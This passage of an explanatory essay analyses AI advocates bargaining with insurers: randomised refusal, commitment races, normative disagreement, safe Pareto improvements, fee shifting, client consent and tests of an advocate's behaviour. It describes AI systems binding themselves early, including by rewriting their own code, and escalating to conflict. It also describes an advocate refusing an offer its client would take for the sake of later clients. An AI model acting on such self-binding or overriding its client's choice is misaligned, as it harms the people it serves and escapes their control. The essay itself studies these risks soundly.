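A counterparty that knows the rule has no reason to demand more than 50, and one that sincerely disagrees about what is fair can still reach a deal most of the time. The client's expected loss from the rule is largest at a demand of 70, where it is 9.

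The advocate's refusals have to be final. If the counterparty can repeat a demand after a refusal, at least one of two attempts succeeds 91% of the time, and its expected payoff is about 64. Outcome training would also gradually remove the rule, because the advocate scores 30 by accepting every demand for 70 and only 21 by following the rule. A developer would therefore do better to put the rule in code, where retraining cannot change it.

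Whether stubbornness pays also depends on how other advocates behave. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post notes that refusals must be frequent enough to outweigh the gains from the few who accept unfair terms. If a fifth of advocates always accept 70 and the counterparty cannot tell them apart, the others have to accept less than 64% of the time to make the demand unprofitable. If more than 71% always accept, the demand is profitable even if all the others refuse.

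Yudkowsky adds that a refusal has to leave the other side worse off after counting its other opportunities. This condition is hard to meet with insurers. If refusing a low settlement means dropping the claim, the insurer gains from the refusal. If it means appealing, the insurer in the earlier example still saves $160 on a valid $500 claim, so no acceptance rate is low enough to make denial unprofitable.

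### When both sides are firm

Random refusal works best when the two sides roughly agree about what is fair. If each thinks it deserves 55 out of 100, each will accept the other's demand up to about 82% of the time. If each thinks it deserves 70, the limit falls to 43%, and most negotiations fail even though neither side is trying to exploit the other.

The danger grows if each side can bind itself before it knows what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit as early as possible, because whoever commits first can force the other to adapt. Early commitments are also ill-informed. In his example, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use different formulas for a fair split. Each later sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

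Kokotajlo grants that intelligent agents might see this coming, but argues that waiting to think lets the other side commit first. He responds to the objection that damaging fights are rare among people partly by arguing that software can bind itself far more easily than a person can, by changing its own code. In a discussion of a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a commenter argues that a policy like Yudkowsky's already solves the problem, since nobody would rationally threaten an agent known to follow it. The agenda's author answers that the other side may have made its commitment earlier, when it expected a different policy.

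The risk is milder in insurance appeals because an insurer and an advocate meet thousands of times, can see each other's record, and can change a rule that produces only deadlock. Negotiations would still fail for months before that change, which is serious for a patient waiting for treatment.

Experiments with simple learning agents show that honest disagreement about fairness can make cooperation fail. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) trained agents separately and then paired them. The agents usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to do so, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had learned different ideas of fairness and the game had several defensible outcomes, such as one with a larger total and another with a more equal split. Some agents treated partners with a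 different idea of fairness as cheats and punished them.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a list of acceptable principles instead of one. If its partner is following a different principle on the list, such an agent picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed principles. Pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts two principles ends up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only one. A stubborn insurer could exploit this by insisting on whichever defensible principle favours it.

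The list of acceptable principles does limit how much a stubborn counterparty can gain. Stastny and colleagues give an example with two outcomes, one worth 15 and 10 to the two players and the other worth 1 and 11. The second has a smaller total, is less equal and leaves the worse-off player with less, so no impartial principle recommends it. An advocate could accept any impartial principle and still refuse such an outcome. But the agents in these experiments knew exactly what every outcome was worth to their partners, and an advocate facing an insurer does not.

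### Making conflict cheaper

Another approach is to leave the bargaining unchanged but make its failures less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back. If only one side demands it, that side gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. If both demand it with their armies, they fight and each gets −3.

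The countries could agree to instruct their representatives to send only political leaders, not armies, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choices with the same scores as before, so they should make the same decisions. But when both demand the desert, each country's actual payoff is now 1 instead of −3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war would break out in one case in 16. Replacing war with a clash between leaders raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement because neither country is worse off, however the representatives would have played. Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, since otherwise one could send an army against an opponent without one.

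An insurer and an advocate might agree to replace any trial with a cheap arbitration, but still bargain as if the trial's costs applied. This would save money, but it would not make stubbornness less profitable, because the same side would still give in on the same terms.

Each side may also fear that the other will demand more once conflict does less damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, therefore looks for conditions under which both sides would take part. One possible condition is that each side must demand what it would have demanded if the other had refused. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. The Center still needs to check those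 assumptions. One is that each side can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, and an insurer's claims department offers no proof of this.

### Making refusal expensive

Courts and regulators can change how much the insurer gains by refusing claims. In the $500 example, refusing saves the insurer an average of $160 per claim even when every customer contests, because the insurer loses only 60% of contested cases and spends $40 on each.

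Fee shifting makes the losing side pay the winner's costs, and it can apply to both sides or only to the insurer. Suppose an appeal costs the customer $60 and the insurer $40, and the insurer loses 60% of appeals. If only a losing insurer has to pay, the rule costs it another $36 on average and reduces its saving from $160 to $124. If losing customers must also pay the insurer's costs, the saving is $140. Charging interest discourages delay. At 18% a year, six months' interest on $500 is $45, or $27 on average, since the insurer would pay it in 60% of cases. Interest and the one-sided rule together still leave the insurer with a saving of $97, so neither is a strong deterrent in a small appeal.

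Fee shifting matters much more in court. Suppose a customer has a 60% chance of winning $7,000 and each side spends $5,000 on lawyers. If each side pays its own costs, as is usual in the United States, the customer loses $800 on average by suing. If a losing insurer must pay the customer's costs but a losing customer doesn't have to pay the insurer's, the customer gains $2,200 on average. If the loser always pays both sides' costs, the average gain is only $200, and the customer has a 40% chance of owing $10,000. A rule that favours claimants would therefore deter stubborn insurers best, but it would also make some weak lawsuits worth bringing.

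In Texas disputes over uninsured-motorist cover, insurers reportedly became less willing to settle once they no longer risked paying the claimant's fees. This is some evidence that the risk of paying fees affects willingness to settle, but the article from UT Law CLE is one account by practitioners and does not compare Texas with other states.

Bad-faith damages are added to the money owed to punish an insurer that knew it should pay. The amount needed to remove the gain from denying claims depends on how many customers contest. The table shows the extra payment per lost case that would make denying this claim cost as much as paying it.

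| Share of customers who contest | Damages needed in each lost case |
|---|---|
| 100% | $267 |
| 50% | $1,100 |
| 10% | $7,767 |
| 1% | $82,767 |

Damages of over $80,000 for a $500 claim would frighten insurers into paying doubtful claims too, and premiums would rise. An AI advocate that raised the share of denials contested from 1% to 10% would cut the damages needed for deterrence by more than 90%. However, federal law generally limits patients in employer health plans to the benefits they were owed and sometimes legal fees, so most Americans with insurance from work cannot recover such damages.

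Outside review raises the chance that a wrongful denial will be overturned, and automatic review spares the customer a second appeal. The higher reversal rates in Medicare Advantage, where review is automatic, are consistent with such an effect but could have other causes.

Pooling claims spreads the cost of a dispute. If 200 patients have the same drug refused for the same reason, a $20,000 expert report costs each of them $100. An AI advocate is well placed to find such groups because it sees many denial letters. The tobacco settlements show that pooling can get even defendants who had never settled before to do so, although the states that sued were far richer and could wait much longer than most groups of patients. Pooling is harder when each patient's medical history matters, and weak claims in the group can weaken the strong ones.

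### Whose case is it?

These penalties work only if somebody contests the refusal, which is sometimes not in the current client's interest. If an advocate randomly refuses a demand for 70, its client gets nothing instead of the 30 available, and later clients get better offers as a result. A lawyer who does this breaches a duty to the client, who has the right to decide whether to settle. A software company that is not practising law may have no such duty, so its clients depend on the contract terms about whose interests come first.

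The interests of the present client and later clients conflict when the counterparty offers something now, or when fighting takes time the present client does not have. When an appeal is free to the patient and no settlement has been offered, fighting helps both the patient and later clients.

Clients might agree to the rule before they know which of them will lose by it. Suppose that without the rule every counterparty demands 70, so each client gets 30. With the rule, a client gets 50 if the counterparty switches to demanding 50, and an expected 21 if it still demands 70. A new client should prefer the rule if at least 31% of counterparties switch. Once a demand for 70 arrives, though, the same client would rather take the 30, and a lawyer generally cannot hold a client to an advance promise not to settle.

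Compensation would remove most of that temptation. If 80% of counterparties switched, the provider could pay every refused client the 30 they missed at an average cost of 1.8 per client, while the typical client gained 20. This works when the loss is financial, but not for a patient who needed the treatment. It also doesn't help if the counterparty takes years to respond, because the clients who lose out in the meantime will be different people from those who benefit.

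Organisations with many cases can consent more easily. A hospital that appeals denials of its own bills bears the losses and collects the later gains, so it can decide whether to fight a hopeless-looking denial. A union or a patients' association could decide for its members, if they can vote on the choice and leave. A drugmaker that pays for patients' appeals is less suited to decide, because it might want to fight on for a precedent when the patient would accept a different drug. American professional rules require lawyers to get each client's informed consent in writing when they settle for several clients together. The same requirement would be a sensible minimum for AI providers.

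### How a provider could test its own advocate

A provider can test whether its advocate avoids stubborn insurers by giving it two versions of a case with the same policy wording, medical records and reason for denial, but different insurers. The format of each denial letter should match the insurer, since a model could recognise an insurer by its letters. The provider would then compare whether the advocate recommends an appeal, how high it ranks the case, how much evidence it gathers and what settlement it would accept.

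Suppose the provider runs 500 such pairs. In 50 of them, the advocate drops the case only when the insurer is the stubborn one, and in 10, only when it is the other. If the name made no difference, those 60 pairs should split about evenly, with a standard deviation of about four, so a split of 50 to 10 would be strong evidence that the name matters. The advocate could still be right to drop those cases, so the provider should also appeal a random sample of the cases it drops and keep a record of every client it turns away.

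To test how its advocate concedes, the provider can have it negotiate with two simulated counterparties that have the same reservation price, one that bargains normally and one that refuses to move. The advocate passes if the one that refuses to move earns no more than the other. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, refusing to move lowered the seller's earnings against GPT-5.4, which would have passed, but raised them against the trained buyer, which would have failed. A third counterparty should wait until just before the deadline, which would have revealed the weakness in the freight formula. A fourth should have a reservation price close to its demand, so that an advocate cannot pass by refusing everyone.

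The provider would need to repeat these tests after every round of training, because an advocate that passes now can still learn from later refusals.
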